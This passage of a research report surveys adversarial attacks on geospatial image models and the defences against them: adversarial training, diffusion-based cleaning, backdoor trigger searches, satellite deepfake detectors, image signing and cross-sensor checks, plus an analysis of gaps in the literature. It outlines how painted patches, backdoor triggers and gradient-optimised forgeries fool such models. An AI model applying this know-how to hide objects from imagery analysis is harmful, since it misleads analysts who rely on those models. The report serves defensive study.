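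Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2025), based mainly at Southeast University in Nanjing, ran such attacks on models for hyperspectral images. *Revisiting Adversarial Training under Hyperspectral Image* compares plain adversarial training with RSAT, an earlier version made for remote sensing. RSAT trains first on unaltered images and then on altered and unaltered ones together. The table gives the percentage of correct answers on ordinary images and under AutoAttack, a standard set of four strong attacks.

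| Dataset | Plain training, ordinary images | Plain training, attacked | RSAT, ordinary images | RSAT, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pavia | 97.1 | 72.9 | 86.8 | 25.2 |
| Houston | 92.5 | 27.5 | 95.8 | 3.6 |
| Washington | 88.1 | 77.8 | 94.3 | 36.9 |

RSAT had the highest ordinary accuracy on the Houston images but gave almost no protection there, so ordinary accuracy alone is not enough to choose a defence. Its designers built it for radar and ordinary optical images, so it may do better on those. The protection from plain training also varied widely across the three datasets, so a good result on one sensor is a poor guide to another.

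On two of the hyperspectral datasets, adversarial training concentrated the remaining errors in a single class. In the images of Pavia University, that class was meadow, and an unusually large share of the errors were patches of bare soil that the model classified as meadow. Such errors would help someone trying to hide an excavation. Zhang and colleagues did not see the same concentration on two sets of ordinary optical images.

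The better-known drawback is lower accuracy on images that have not been attacked. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared 186 adversarially trained models for everyday images with ordinary models. Against ordinary models of the same or a similar design, the average loss ranged from 3.5 to 17.5 percentage points across four sets of tests. On ImageNet, with ε at 4/255, the average loss was 8.5 points, and the adversarially trained models classified only 47% of attacked images correctly.

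Those two ImageNet figures give a rough idea of when the defence pays. Assume that an undefended model gets every attacked image wrong and that all errors matter equally. Adversarial training then reduces the total number of errors only if the share of attacked images is above

8.5 / (8.5 + 46.7) ≈ 15%

Few operators face anything like that. Missing one hidden missile launcher may matter as much as mislabelling many fields, but an operator who expects almost no attacks can reasonably choose not to use this defence.

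Adversarial training may reduce ordinary accuracy by a smaller amount in some geospatial models. When Zhang and colleagues applied it to six networks designed for hyperspectral images, ordinary accuracy changed by less than two points in either direction. But each dataset they used is essentially one scene, so the test pixels closely resemble the training pixels. A model that has to work in a new country might lose more accuracy.

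A study of street-level photographs supports that suspicion. In *Anchored Rank-Adversarial Fine-Tuning of Pretrained Visual Place Recognition Models*, Kira, Rasheed and Mazzara (2026) defended models that locate a photograph by finding the most similar one in a database. Under a white-box attack with an ε of only 1/255, two leading models ranked the right place first at most 0.2% of the time.

The researchers set a limit in advance: they would give up no more than five points of ordinary accuracy on their validation images. Plain adversarial training produced no usable model within that limit. Their own method adds an anchor, which penalises the model when its description of an attacked photograph drifts from the original model's description of the clean one. Within the limit, this raised one model's success rate under attack from zero to 47% and the other's from zero to 55%. Stronger search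 methods did not break the defence, and the researchers found no sign of gradient masking. But ordinary accuracy fell by up to 24 points on two test sets that differed sharply from the training photographs.

An attacker can defeat adversarial training by making changes outside the range used in training. A painted patch can turn black pixels white, which is far more than a budget of 4/255 allows, and attacks with larger budgets also do more damage. Kira and colleagues excluded patches and attacks on the database, and call their results empirical, not certified. A certified defence comes with a proof that no change within the budget can alter the answer. The *Survey on Remote Sensing Scene Classification* (2026) lists such defences among the advances the field still needs.

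### Cleaning the image first

A defender can leave the model alone and clean its input instead. Yu, Ghamisi and Xu (2023), in *Universal Adversarial Defense in Remote Sensing Based on Pre-trained Denoising Diffusion Models*, did this with UAD-RS, which uses a diffusion model, the type of network behind many image generators. It first drowns the perturbation in random noise:

x_noisy = √a · x_adv + √(1 − a) · noise

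Here *a* is close to 1 for light noise and falls towards 0 as the noise increases. A network trained on clean overhead images then removes the noise in small steps. It should rebuild the roofs and roads, which are common in its training images, but not the attacker's pattern.

The noise must be strong enough to remove the perturbation without destroying the scene. UAD-RS therefore tries 12 noise levels on 100 attacked images and chooses the one that makes their internal features most similar to those of clean images. This favours the defence, because a real operator would seldom have 100 images attacked in the same way, or know which ones they were.

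Yu and colleagues tested seven attacks on two scene-classification datasets and two segmentation datasets. These are the percentages of images that the classifier ResNet18 got right in two of the attacks:

| Images | UCM, no defence | UCM, cleaned | AID, no defence | AID, cleaned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White-box attack (Carlini–Wagner) | 0.0 | 66.9 | 0.0 | 57.3 |
| Black-box attack (Mixup-Attack) | 3.6 | 49.0 | 0.1 | 34.5 |

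The same classifier got about 96% of unattacked images right on both datasets, so cleaning recovered much of the lost accuracy but far from all of it. Cleaning also worked less well on unfamiliar images. When the diffusion model was trained on UCM and used to clean AID images, accuracy under the white-box attack was 38.6% instead of 57.3%. An agency that bought images from a new satellite might have to retrain the diffusion model.

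The white-box attacks targeted the classifier alone, and the black-box images came from an existing collection, so neither took the cleaning into account. An adaptive attacker could in principle calculate gradients through the noise and denoising steps, though this takes a lot of computing. The figures in the table are therefore best read as an upper limit on the protection.

In *Defense against Adversarial Cloud Attack on Remote Sensing Salient Object Detection* (2024), Sun, Fu and colleagues built a cleaner for a particular disguise. Their attack adjusts the brightness of an image and adds artificial cloud, so that a detector fails to mark the objects that stand out. Their defence, DefenseNet, learns from pairs of attacked and clean images to turn one into the other. They also built a version on FFA-Net, an existing network for removing haze. The scores are F-scores out of 100 for the detector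 they attacked:

| Image | No defence | JPEG compression | DefenseNet | DefenseNet on FFA-Net |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary cloud | 82.5 | 79.1 | 77.5 | 83.2 |
| Adversarial cloud | 25.7 | 62.3 | 82.3 | 81.8 |
| Attack not used in training (VMIFGSM) | 13.3 | 27.1 | 32.7 | 53.4 |

DefenseNet restored the score almost completely under the cloud attack it had trained on, but much less under the unfamiliar attack. The basic version also lowered the score by five points on ordinary cloudy images, which are far more common than attacked ones.

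As the JPEG column shows, compression alone recovered 64% of the performance lost to the adversarial cloud, so the attack was fragile. An attacker who expected compression could have designed for it. Sun and colleagues also computed the attack on the detector alone, without DefenseNet.

| Study | Defence | Did the attack target the defended system? |
|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | Adversarial training, hyperspectral images | Yes, with several strong attacks |
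| Kira and colleagues | Anchored adversarial training, street photographs | Yes, with checks for gradient masking |
| Yu and colleagues | Cleaning with a diffusion model | No |
| Sun and colleagues | Cleaning of adversarial cloud | No |

The adversarially trained models have worse scores partly because their test was harder. Ranking models by comparing a score of 27.5% from the first row with one of 66.9% from the third would give the wrong order, or at least an unproven one.

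### Restoring patched objects and finding backdoors

A patch on a car's roof confuses the detector and also hides part of the car. One defence treats the patch as an obstruction and uses a network to restore the covered part before detection. Fu and colleagues report that Pathak et al. made object detection from drones more reliable this way.

This defence suits the roof patches in the car trial better than the patterns around model aircraft, which don't cover the aircraft and so leave nothing to restore. An adaptive attacker could also optimise a patch through the restoring network, so that the restored roof is still misleading. A network that readily fills in missing cars may also add cars that aren't there.

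To find a backdoor, a defender can look for the trigger in the training data. Liezenga and colleagues, who poisoned detectors of military vehicles, also built a tool called AutoDetect to do this. Its network learns to compress and rebuild small pieces of images, and any piece it rebuilds badly is suspect. This method should catch a garish patch, but it might miss Bishoff and colleagues' picture of foliage, because such images normally contain foliage.

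A defender who has only the finished model can search for the trigger by optimisation. For each label, they look for the smallest pattern that makes the model give that label to almost any image. In the experiment by Islam and colleagues, a square two pixels wide was enough for "river". If every other label needed a much larger pattern, the defender would have good reason to suspect that the trigger was linked to "river".

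The wavelet trigger of Dräger and colleagues would be harder to find in this way. It covers the whole image rather than a small area, and it makes the model label each class as the next one on the list, so no single label stands out. A developer should also repeat the search after fine-tuning, in case the model has a delayed backdoor such as the one in *Poison-then-Hide*.

### Detecting forged images

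A manipulation detector is meant to identify images that have been tampered with, rather than to protect the model's answer. Early work on satellite images includes *Deep fake geography?* (2021), in which Zhao, Zhang and colleagues used a generative network, CycleGAN, to make one city's streets look like another's. Their dataset has 4,032 real and 4,032 fake images.

Those fakes are no longer a good test. Arndt, Dias and colleagues (2026), in *GDD*, trained five modern detectors on them. Because the detectors had learned to recognise images from one old generator, they scored 98% to 100% on test images from the same dataset but 45% to 64% on a newer one, where guessing would score 50%.

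Oak Ridge National Laboratory in the United States published the newer dataset in two stages. *Towards a satellite image manipulation and deepfake localization benchmark dataset* (Arndt, Varshney and colleagues, 2026) describes the prototype, released in August, which has 30 genuine and 30 altered images. Ten of the altered images contain a random square from another image, ten contain an object such as a car or a helipad in a sensible place, and ten contain something a diffusion model painted in. Each altered image comes with a mask that marks the changed pixels, because an analyst needs to know which building is false as well as whether the image was altered.

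A diffusion model tends to fill whatever space it is given, which can produce an aircraft far too big for its runway. The researchers therefore used each image's pixel size to scale the new object to its true size in metres. They acknowledge that the prototype is too small to train a detector, and they published no detector scores with it.

The full dataset of 18,410 images followed in November. It is used to test detectors on images from the same generators and sources as the training data, on fakes from generators not in the training data, and on images where both the generators and the sources of real images are new. The table shows the percentage of images that each detector labelled correctly after training on this dataset.

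| Detector | Familiar generators and sources | New generators | New generators and sources |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIDE | 99 | 89 | 81 |
| DINOv3-sup | 99 | 85 | 82 |
| Co-Spy | 95 | 86 | 69 |
| SimLBR | 94 | 85 | 79 |
| UnivFD | 65 | 63 | 70 |

The averages don't show how badly detectors failed on some image sources. DINOv3-sup, the best detector in the last column, missed 232 of 333 fakes from the RSPaint generator. Co-Spy labelled 272 of 333 genuine images from one new source as fake. Cloudy, low-contrast and featureless scenes were among the hardest genuine images to classify, and satellites take many such images.

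Most alarms would be false in ordinary use. On the new generators and sources, DINOv3-sup recognised 93% of the real images and 72% of the fakes. If one image in 1,000 were forged, screening 1,000 images would produce about 70 false alarms and a 72% chance of catching the forgery. That error rate may be acceptable for a newsroom checking one suspicious picture, but not for an agency screening every image it receives.

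The ability to find altered pixels transfers even less well to new datasets. A network called TruFor, trained on an older dataset, scored 95 out of 100 on that dataset and 27 on the new Oak Ridge images. Training on the new images raised the second score to 80. But the test used kinds of alteration the network had seen in training, and one generator produced all the painted-in regions. Arndt and colleagues name both as limitations.

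Zaveri and Maiya (2026), in *Towards a Better Characterization of Adversarial Attacks in Geospatial Imagery*, reached a similar conclusion with a wider range of attacks. They tested 20 network designs on generated images, faint perturbations and adversarial patches. Generated images and patches were usually easier to separate from genuine images when the test data resembled the training data. Images with faint perturbations, which people cannot see, were the hardest to separate from genuine ones. Good scores did not carry over reliably to new variants of the manipulations or to images from outside the dataset.

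The Oak Ridge team made its forgeries look realistic but did not optimise them against the detectors. A forger who downloads a public detector can do so with the gradient methods used in other attacks. The drop from 99% to 81% therefore came from changed conditions alone, before any attempt to evade detection.

### Comparing passes, sensors and suppliers

Geoawesome's *Satellite Deepfakes Need More Than a "Real or Fake" Label* recommends comparing a doubtful image with earlier and later ones and with images from other sensors and independent suppliers, and checking that its metadata are consistent. This trade-press advice is sensible, but the article does not measure how much each comparison helps.

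A calculation can at least show what the gain depends on. Take the secret hall at the nuclear site again, and suppose that an optical model and a radar model each miss such a hall 10% of the time. Analysts look whenever either model reports something. If the two models err independently, both miss the hall in

0.1 × 0.1 = 1% of cases

Now suppose that half of each model's misses have a common cause. Perhaps both learned from the same faulty building outlines. In 5% of cases, then, both models fail together. In the other 95%, each must miss about 5.3% of halls by itself to keep its overall rate at 10%, so both fail in

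0.05 + 0.95 × 0.053² ≈ 5.3% of cases

The second sensor still helps, but it cuts misses by about half instead of nine-tenths. The models could also fail together for other reasons, such as using the same public encoder or relying on the same misaligned map. Two suppliers may even be reselling the same satellite's image, in which case their agreement adds no evidence.

If a painted pattern makes the optical model miss the hall 90% of the time without affecting radar, which finds nine halls in ten, the pair still misses no more than 10% as long as analysts look when *either* model reports. This limit holds however the two models' errors are related. If analysts wait for both models to agree, the pair misses at least 90%, and fooling one sensor is enough. Acting on either report is safer but leads to more false alarms. If each model raises one at 5% of empty sites, analysts may have to look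 at nearly twice as many empty sites as with one model.

Extra bands protected the cloud detector from paint, but they can't replace a second sensor because they share one instrument and one file. Separate satellites with separate ground stations are a better safeguard.

Comparing images from different dates fails if the deception was already in place when the first image was taken. It also fails if the attacker has altered the older image, unless someone goes back to the archived raw data.

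Coordinates allow further checks that need no second image. Place and time fix the height of the sun, and the length of a shadow on flat ground follows:

shadow = height of object ÷ tan(height of sun above the horizon)

Shadows can expose a forged building. With the sun at 40 degrees, a hall 20 metres tall casts a shadow of 24 metres. If a forger copied the hall from a picture taken with the sun at 60 degrees, its shadow will be only 12 metres long and may point the wrong way. An analyst who knows the pixel size can also spot oversized aircraft, and orbital records show whether the named satellite could have been overhead. These checks catch careless forgers, but a careful one can look up the same coordinates, and the Oak Ridge team's correctly scaled fakes would pass the size check.

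### Signing images at source

A digital signature can show that a file has not changed since a particular organisation signed it. The supplier computes a short fingerprint of the file and signs it with a secret key. Anyone with the matching public key can check the signature, and changing a single pixel makes the check fail. An agency that rejected unsigned or altered files would block the faint perturbations used in most digital experiments, unless the attacker altered the image before it was signed.

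A supplier that signs images at the ground station would certify a false downlink signal as readily as a true one. Signing on board the satellite would prevent this, but mainly for satellites not yet launched. Calibration and map alignment also legitimately change the pixels, so each processing step has to check the signature on its input, sign its own output and record what it did.

| Check | File altered after delivery | False downlink signal | Pattern painted on a roof |
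|---|---|---|---|
| Signature added by the supplier | Catches it | Misses it | Misses it |
| Signature added on board, then at each step | Catches it | Catches it | Misses it |
| Radar image from another satellite | Likely to expose a hidden building | Likely to expose a hidden building | Likely to expose a hidden building |

Signatures would help the public less. Screenshots and most genuine pictures on social media carry no signature, so a missing one does not show that a picture is fake. Geoawesome therefore treats provenance as one layer of defence among several. A dishonest supplier, or someone with a stolen key, could also put valid signatures on false images.

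Even a perfect signing system can only verify that an image file is authentic. If a state paints an adversarial pattern on a building's roof, the satellite records the paint accurately and the supplier signs a genuine image, but the model still misses the building.

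## How much research there is, and what it leaves out

Two of the four defences against small perturbations were never tested against an attacker who knew about them. Some authors consider the whole literature thin. *A comprehensive GeoAI review* (Boutayeb, Lahsen-cherif and El Khadimi, 2024) calls research on adversarial attacks against geospatial models "insufficiently explored" and gives three papers as examples. One attacks and defends scene classifiers, one attacks a model that analyses vehicle trajectories, and one proposes a defence for satellite images.

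Boutayeb and colleagues cite more than 400 works, which they found by searching Scopus and Google Scholar for uses of geospatial AI in areas such as farming, water management and health care. Security was not one of their search areas, and a search for irrigation models will turn up few papers on fooling them. The figure of three papers is therefore not a count of all the research in the field.

### What the surveys cover

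Xu and colleagues did look for security research. Their survey, released as a preprint in 2022 and a journal article in 2023, covers adversarial attacks, backdoors, federated learning, uncertainty and explainability. It describes representative works on each topic and does not aim to be complete, but its part on adversarial examples still describes about 16 studies of remote-sensing models. Nine contain attacks and nine contain defences, including two that contain both.

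The survey's part on backdoors describes only two studies of satellite or aerial images, one led by Brewer and the other by Dräger. The survey's other backdoor studies concern drones' computing systems, self-driving cars and traffic control. Brewer's team also tried a defence that sorts each class's training images into two groups by how the network's last layers respond to them. Poisoned images tend to end up in their own group.

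Xu and colleagues wrote that most attacks in the field targeted scene classification, and that object detection and video tracking remained "untouched". They were wrong about object detection, because Du and colleagues had fooled a car detector outdoors with printed patches in 2021. Specialists can overlook such studies, so their claims about gaps in the research need checking.

Two reviews released as preprints in 2024, one by Ghamisi and colleagues and the other by Boutayeb and colleagues, give very different impressions of the research. Ghamisi and colleagues write that researchers have found adversarial examples in many areas of Earth observation, and that work on attacks and defences has spread to more subtopics. Security is one theme of their review, alongside bias, privacy and ethics.

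Pedram Ghamisi also co-wrote the 2022 survey, the 2026 study of change detection, and the papers on the Mixup-Attack, the wavelet backdoor and the diffusion-model defence. The field is probably still fairly small, since one person has contributed to so much of its central work.

There is still enough research to fill a long review. *A Comprehensive Study on the Robustness of Deep Learning* (2024), led by Shaohui Mei, takes up 50 journal pages and combines a survey with new tests of image classifiers and object detectors.

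Broader surveys tend to leave adversarial attacks to future work. *Foundation Models in Remote Sensing* (2026) recommends that developers account for sensor noise, unfamiliar conditions and extreme events during training, all of which can happen without an attacker. *Self-Supervised Representation Learning for Geospatial Objects* (2024) mentions poisoning and adversarial examples, but as problems that future methods could address.

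English-language searches also miss some work. For example, a study of recognition models for multi-source remote-sensing images, published in a Chinese journal, cites a 24-page review of adversarial robustness. That review appeared in the *Journal of Radars* in 2021, a year before the survey by Xu and colleagues.

### Counting the papers

The best available count covers adversarial machine learning as a whole. Security researcher Nicholas Carlini kept a list of papers on adversarial examples that had 13,697 entries when updates stopped in September 2025, according to Waseda University's *New pages*. A Waseda research group has continued the list using a classifier trained on Carlini's selection, adding 2,806 preprints between 15 September 2025 and 1 September 2026.

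The list has 226 papers for August 2026. Three of their titles name remote sensing or aerial object detection, including the change-detection study by Yu, Xu and Ghamisi. That is a share of

3 / 226 ≈ 1.3%

If the same share held for the whole period, the list would contain about 37 such papers. But this estimate extrapolates from only three papers, so by chance alone the true share could be anywhere from about 0.3% to 4%, or from under 10 papers to just over 100.

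A low share does not by itself show neglect, because adversarial machine learning has many branches. In the same month, four titles mentioned self-driving vehicles and one mentioned medical images. By this narrow comparison, remote sensing gets about as much attention as self-driving vehicles, where the danger of a fooled model is much better known.

Titles are a crude guide, however, because a paper may test satellite images without saying so in its title. *TwinIR*, one of the August papers, concerns attacks on models that build detailed road maps for self-driving cars, and whether that counts as geospatial depends on the definition. The classifier also includes many papers about tricking language models into breaking their rules, and one about a mathematical game of allocating defences. Counting only attacks on image models would raise remote sensing's share.

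Judging whether geospatial researchers neglect security also requires knowing how much they publish on AI in general. Two charts provide rough measures. Xu and colleagues plot the cumulative number of AI papers in a group of remote-sensing journals over ten years. Ghamisi and colleagues plot the yearly number in a single journal from 2014 to 2023, using a Google Scholar search for "remote sensing" together with "machine learning" or "deep learning". Neither chart shows security papers separately.

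Dividing the Waseda figure by either of these would compare preprints from 2026 with journal articles from earlier years that were selected differently. There seems to be no sound published figure for the share of geospatial AI research that deals with attacks. It would not be hard to produce one by searching a single database for papers on AI and overhead images, searching those results for work on attacks, and reading a random sample to estimate how many papers each search wrongly included or missed.

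### Attack and defence

Reviews of AI security tend to cite more papers on attacks than on defences. In *AI Security Research Should Better Incentivize Defense Research* (2026), Youqian Zhang sorted the works cited in 16 reviews of AI security and privacy. After removing duplicates, Zhang counted 644 attack papers and 518 defence papers, a ratio of 1.24 to 1. Zhang also looked at 21 other surveys, and the average ratio was 2.15 to 1 across the 15 that allowed one to be calculated.

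These ratios depend heavily on which reviews are in the sample. One review of black-box attacks cited 34 attack papers for every defence paper, while reviews organised around a defence cited more defence papers than attack papers. The ratios also vary by field of publication. Among the cited papers from computer-vision conferences, attacks outnumbered defences by 4.6 to 1 at CVPR and 17 to 1 at ECCV. Among those from NeurIPS, a general machine-learning conference, there were slightly more defences than attacks.

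Most geospatial security research is about images, so computer vision is the fairest comparison. The nine attack and nine defence studies in the survey by Xu and colleagues look balanced by comparison. Sixteen hand-picked studies cannot show that geospatial research is more balanced than the rest of computer vision, but they give no sign that it is less balanced.

### A sample of 29 studies

The table classifies a sample of 29 experiments on geospatial models or on detectors of altered overhead images. The sample overrepresents unusual studies, such as outdoor trials, because those are often the most informative.

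One of the attacks is meant to protect people. In *Defending from GeoLocalization through Adversarial Road Trips* (2026), Niccoli, Becattini and Seidenari alter photographs slightly so that a model cannot infer where they were taken. Their method uses the spatial structure of the problem to find stronger attacks than standard gradient methods, without a larger perturbation budget.

In the access column, "training data" means that the attacker can alter what the model learns from.

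| Study | Data | Task | Attacker's access | Setting | Attack or defence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Czaja and colleagues | Satellite images | Scene classification | White-box | Simulated | Attack |
| Xu and Ghamisi | Aerial and satellite images | Scene classification, segmentation | Black-box | Digital | Attack |
| Bai and colleagues | Aerial images | Scene classification | Black-box | Digital | Attack |
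| *Physically-Induced Atmospheric Adversarial Perturbations* | Aerial images | Scene classification | Black-box | Simulated | Attack |
| *Generating Transferrable Adversarial Examples via Local Mixing and Logits Optimization* | Optical images | Object recognition | Black-box | Digital | Attack |
| Yu, Xu and Ghamisi | Pairs of images | Change detection | White-box, black-box | Digital | Attack |
| Fu and colleagues | Aerial and satellite images | Description in words | Black-box | Digital | Attack |
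| Han and colleagues | Overhead images | Retrieval of records | White-box | Digital | Attack |
| Su and colleagues | Infrared images | Labelling by image-text models | White-box, black-box | Digital | Attack |
| Du, Law and colleagues | Multispectral images | Cloud detection | White-box | Simulated | Attack |
| *SAIPAS* | SAR | Object recognition | White-box | Simulated | Attack |
| Imgrund and colleagues | Weather data | Forecasting | White-box | Simulated | Attack |
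| Du, Chen and colleagues | Images from a drone and a building | Car detection | White-box | Outdoor | Attack |
| Hartnett and colleagues | Drone video | Vehicle detection | White-box | Outdoor | Attack |
| Lian and colleagues | Photographs of model aircraft | Aircraft detection | White-box, black-box | Scale models | Attack |
| Shrestha and colleagues | Near-vertical images | Vehicle detection, segmentation | White-box or surrogate | Simulated, scale models | Attack |
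| Islam and colleagues | Multispectral images | Scene classification | Training data | Digital | Attack |
| Brewer, Lin and Runfola | Satellite images | Scene and road classification | Training data | Digital | Both |
| Dräger and colleagues | Aerial and satellite images | Scene classification, segmentation | Training data | Digital | Attack |
| Bishoff and colleagues | Multispectral images | Segmentation | Training data | Digital | Attack |
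| Lanier and colleagues | Satellite images | Building classification | Training data, white-box | Digital | Attack |
| Duong and colleagues | Aerial and satellite images | Scene classification | Black-box | Digital | Both |
| Niccoli and colleagues | Photographs | Finding the location | White-box, black-box | Digital | Attack |
| Zhang, Jiang and colleagues | Hyperspectral images | Pixel classification | White-box | Digital | Defence |
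| Yu, Ghamisi and Xu | Aerial and satellite images | Scene classification, segmentation | White-box, black-box | Digital | Defence |
| Sun and colleagues | Optical images | Detection of prominent objects | White-box | Digital | Both |
| Kira and colleagues | Street photographs | Place recognition | White-box | Digital | Defence |
| Arndt and colleagues | Satellite images | Forgery detection | No optimised attack | Digital | Defence |
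| Zaveri and Maiya | Overhead images | Detection of altered images | Varied | Digital | Defence |

Twenty of the 29 studies are purely digital. Twenty-four include an attack and eight include a defence. At least nine involve scene classifiers, more than any other kind of model.

### The case against calling the literature thin

Digital attacks on scene classifiers are well covered. Fu and colleagues list at least four earlier studies of them, beginning with a systematic assessment of targeted and untargeted attacks. Another paper showing that a small perturbation can fool a classifier on a familiar dataset such as UCM would add very little.

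Researchers have also moved into several areas that Xu and colleagues described as neglected in 2022. Xu and colleagues wanted more black-box attacks, and 11 of the 29 studies include one. They also wanted work beyond scene classification, and researchers have since attacked change detectors, vision-language models and weather forecasts. A paper in the August 2026 list presents an attack on the software that drones use to track moving objects, which is a related problem, though Xu and colleagues had satellite video in mind.

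Researchers' claims that a topic is neglected are weak evidence that it is, because a paper is easier to publish if it fills a gap. Rao and colleagues wrote in 2023 that the privacy and security risks of geospatial foundation models had not been fully discussed or addressed, and said they hoped to draw attention to those risks. They may well have been right, but they would have had little reason to write the paper if they had thought the risks were already well covered.

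Authors have reason to say both that their topic is popular and that existing work on it falls short. *Physically-Induced Atmospheric Adversarial Perturbations* reports that adversarial attacks are attracting increasing attention in remote sensing, and that existing weather-based attacks have notable limitations, which its own fog attack is meant to overcome.

Claims to be first are easier to check but often narrow. Li and colleagues describe REOBench as the first study of the robustness of remote-sensing foundation models, and contrast it with earlier work on models built for one task. *On the Adversarial Robustness of Remote Sensing Semantic Change Detection* acknowledges earlier attacks on simpler change detectors, including some that altered only one of the two images. It adds an analysis of models with several connected outputs. Both claims could be true even in a field with many papers,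 because a narrow enough topic is nearly always new.

### Where the gaps are

**Outdoor trials** are rare. The sample has two with full-sized vehicles, from 2021 and 2022, and none with a satellite. There may be others. Ghamisi and colleagues describe a study of patches used against object detection from drones as a physical attack, and *ColorFD*, one of the August 2026 papers, has "physical" in its title. As with radar, though, attacks called "physical" may only be simulated.

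**Deployed systems** are a clearer gap. None of the 29 studies attacked a geospatial system that an agency or company was using. Fu and colleagues came closest by attacking the commercial model GPT-5-mini, but they tested its descriptions of single images, without the other data, routine checks and analysts that would accompany it in an agency.

**Maps and other vector data**, which store the world as points, lines and outlines, do not appear in the sample. The survey of geospatial objects also leaves the study of resistance to attack for future work. Labelling may explain part of this gap. Tools for catching vandalism in OpenStreetMap defend against false data, but their developers seldom describe them as adversarial machine learning.

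**Location records** are also missing from the sample, which is misleading because research on them exists. One of the three papers that Boutayeb and colleagues cite attacks a model of vehicle trajectories. The July 2026 part of the Waseda list includes *Revisiting the Adversarial Robustness of Graph-Based Traffic Forecasting*, whose title implies earlier work on the question. This research appears under transport and computer networks, so a search for remote sensing would miss it.

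**Pretrained geospatial models** were a large gap in the research until recently. REOBench tested them in 2025, but only against ordinary image faults. By the summer of 2026, studies led by Fu, Su and Han had tested attacks on models adapted to overhead images, including GeoChat, RemoteCLIP and GeoRSCLIP. Poisoning, which means altering training data, is less well covered. All five studies of it in the sample used single-task models. None planted a backdoor in a geo-foundation model and checked whether it survived when another developer adapted the model.

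**Adaptive testing** of defences was limited at first. Xu and colleagues point out that the first study of adversarial training for scene classification tested it only against the single-step gradient-sign attack. Later studies of adversarial training used stronger attacks, but the studies that introduced the two image-cleaning defences included no adaptive test.

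## Explanations for the shortage of defensive research

Nobody seems to have asked geospatial researchers why so few of them work on defences, or why some test their defences so lightly. The several possible explanations don't all explain the same gaps. An explanation counts as documented if someone has recorded the cause having that effect, as plausible if the evidence is indirect, and as conjecture if it only fits the facts.

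### Secrecy

The models most worth attacking belong to armies and intelligence agencies, which keep both the models and the images secret, so outsiders cannot test defences on them.

Secrecy hampers even the people who build such models. Pierson writes that classification rules routinely keep developers from the data they need to retrain a model after an adversary adapts. The images are scattered across agencies and classification levels, and moving them between networks is slow. The problem is worst in targeting, where a model may have to tell a T-72 tank from a T-90, which requires fresh, detailed labels.

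Commercial satellites partly helped outsiders get around this, but access to their images shrank in 2026. Planet Labs has more than 200 satellites, which can photograph most of the Earth's land once a day. According to *Blind Spots* (2026), an article in the Columbia Journalism Review, Planet put a four-day delay on new images of the Gulf region on 6 March. Five days later it extended the delay to 14 days and applied it to all of Iran as well. On 4 April it began withholding the images indefinitely.

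*Satellite firm Planet Labs to indefinitely withhold Iran war images* (Shakil, 2026) reports that Planet was complying with a US government request, which Planet said had gone to every supplier of satellite images. Planet would still release some images case by case. Its competitor Vantor said the government had not contacted it, but it had its own limits. CBS News' *Satellite companies curb access to Mideast imagery* reports that Vantor's limits could restrict who may order new images or buy old ones.

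SatNews' *Breaking Orbital Silence* (2026) reported in July that Planet was restoring access to its images of the Middle East. In November, Abdel-Ghani's *US blocks satellite imagery to conceal the impact of its strikes* (2026) described new pressure from the Trump administration on companies to withhold sharp images of conflict zones. Euronews' *Washington kérésére műholdképeket tartanak vissza a közel-keleti háborúról* (2026) then reported that Planet's limits also affected Gaza and southern Lebanon. It is unclear whether Planet had kept some limits since the spring or imposed new ones.

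The European Union also restricts its satellite images of the Middle East to protect European interests against possible threats, according to Noovo Info's *L’UE restreint la diffusion de ses images satellitaires au Moyen-Orient* (2026). Libnanews' *Images satellites* (2026) describes an investigation that found a 24-hour delay for Gaza and the West Bank.

The American limits could become law. Operators in the United States have needed a licence since 1992, and according to CJR, the licence allows the government to order them to withhold images. As of May 2026, the government had never formally used this power, known as shutter control. The House intelligence committee has since passed a bill under which the government would block the public release of images that could harm national security, according to Payload's *Intel Authorization Act Proposes Limiting Commercial EO Access*. The committee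 has also asked for a plan to regulate the whole industry, according to NEWSru.co.il's *Коммерческие спутниковые компании ограничивают съемку Ближнего Востока* (2026). The same article includes the objection that China could easily supply images of the same places.

The main loss for security research is the daily series. Measuring how well repeated passes expose a decoy at an active air base requires frequent, recent images of that base. Without sharp images of the latest strikes, outsiders also cannot check whether a public damage-mapping model still works in southern Lebanon, where UNDP used AI to assess war damage.

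Even so, people with few images can still produce detailed findings. Reporters at the Washington Post could not get new American images of US bases in the Gulf, so they started from pictures that Iran had released and compared them with older Planet images and lower-resolution European ones. CJR reports that they found damage to 217 structures and 11 pieces of equipment at 15 sites.

A bigger problem for this explanation is that the limits began in March 2026, long after researchers had started to call the literature thin. Most experiments on geospatial models use old public datasets, which the limits don't affect, and a 24-hour delay hardly matters to a study that takes a year.

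Secrecy is known to stop outsiders from testing the systems armies use. It does not explain why the two image-cleaning defences were not tested against attacks adapted to them, because their designers had the models, the images and the defences on their own computers.

### Work that stays hidden

Some research on defences may exist but not be public. The US government has funded such research, but much of it is public.

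In 2019 DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, announced Guaranteeing AI Robustness Against Deception (GARD), a programme to develop defences against adversarial attacks and better ways of testing them. Its products include Armory, a free platform that runs attacks against a defence under fixed conditions so that teams can compare results. Armory's test scenarios include aerial scene classification, object detection in satellite images, and a task that combines Sentinel radar and optical images. GARD is not a geospatial programme, so a search for papers on remote sensing could easily miss this work.

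TrojAI, a programme of IARPA, the US intelligence agencies' research arm, looks for backdoors in trained models. NIST, the US standards institute, ran a public contest for the programme in which teams received sets of trained models and had to estimate which ones had backdoors. The first rounds used classifiers of artificial traffic signs, and later rounds included object detectors and language models. The contest is relevant to any developer who downloads a pretrained model, but it provides less evidence about a geo-foundation model adapted to a new sensor.

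Much less is public about the models in use. In 2024 the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA) announced a pilot to accredit AI models for geospatial intelligence under a standard evaluation framework. The announcement described its aims in general terms, such as managing risk and making models more trustworthy, so outsiders cannot tell which attacks, if any, a model has to withstand. In 2025 DARPA started SABER, a programme to build a team that attacks AI-enabled battlefield systems as an enemy would. The results would reveal those systems' weaknesses, so the Pentagon has good reason to keep them secret.

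Pierson gives a rare former insider's account of how the United States uses computer vision in practice. It mentions adversarial manipulation once, in a remark that people expect AI to be accurate, explainable and robust against manipulation all at once, which is more than they expect of human analysts. For targeting, a model's outputs must be reliable across sensors, conditions and time. Checking for this might expose a pattern painted to fool one camera, but it is a test of reliability that applies whether or not anyone is trying to fool the model.

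The agencies may do such tests in secret. Pierson notes that the paper had to go through prepublication review. A former official who knew of secret defences could not have described them, so the paper is little evidence of whether they exist.

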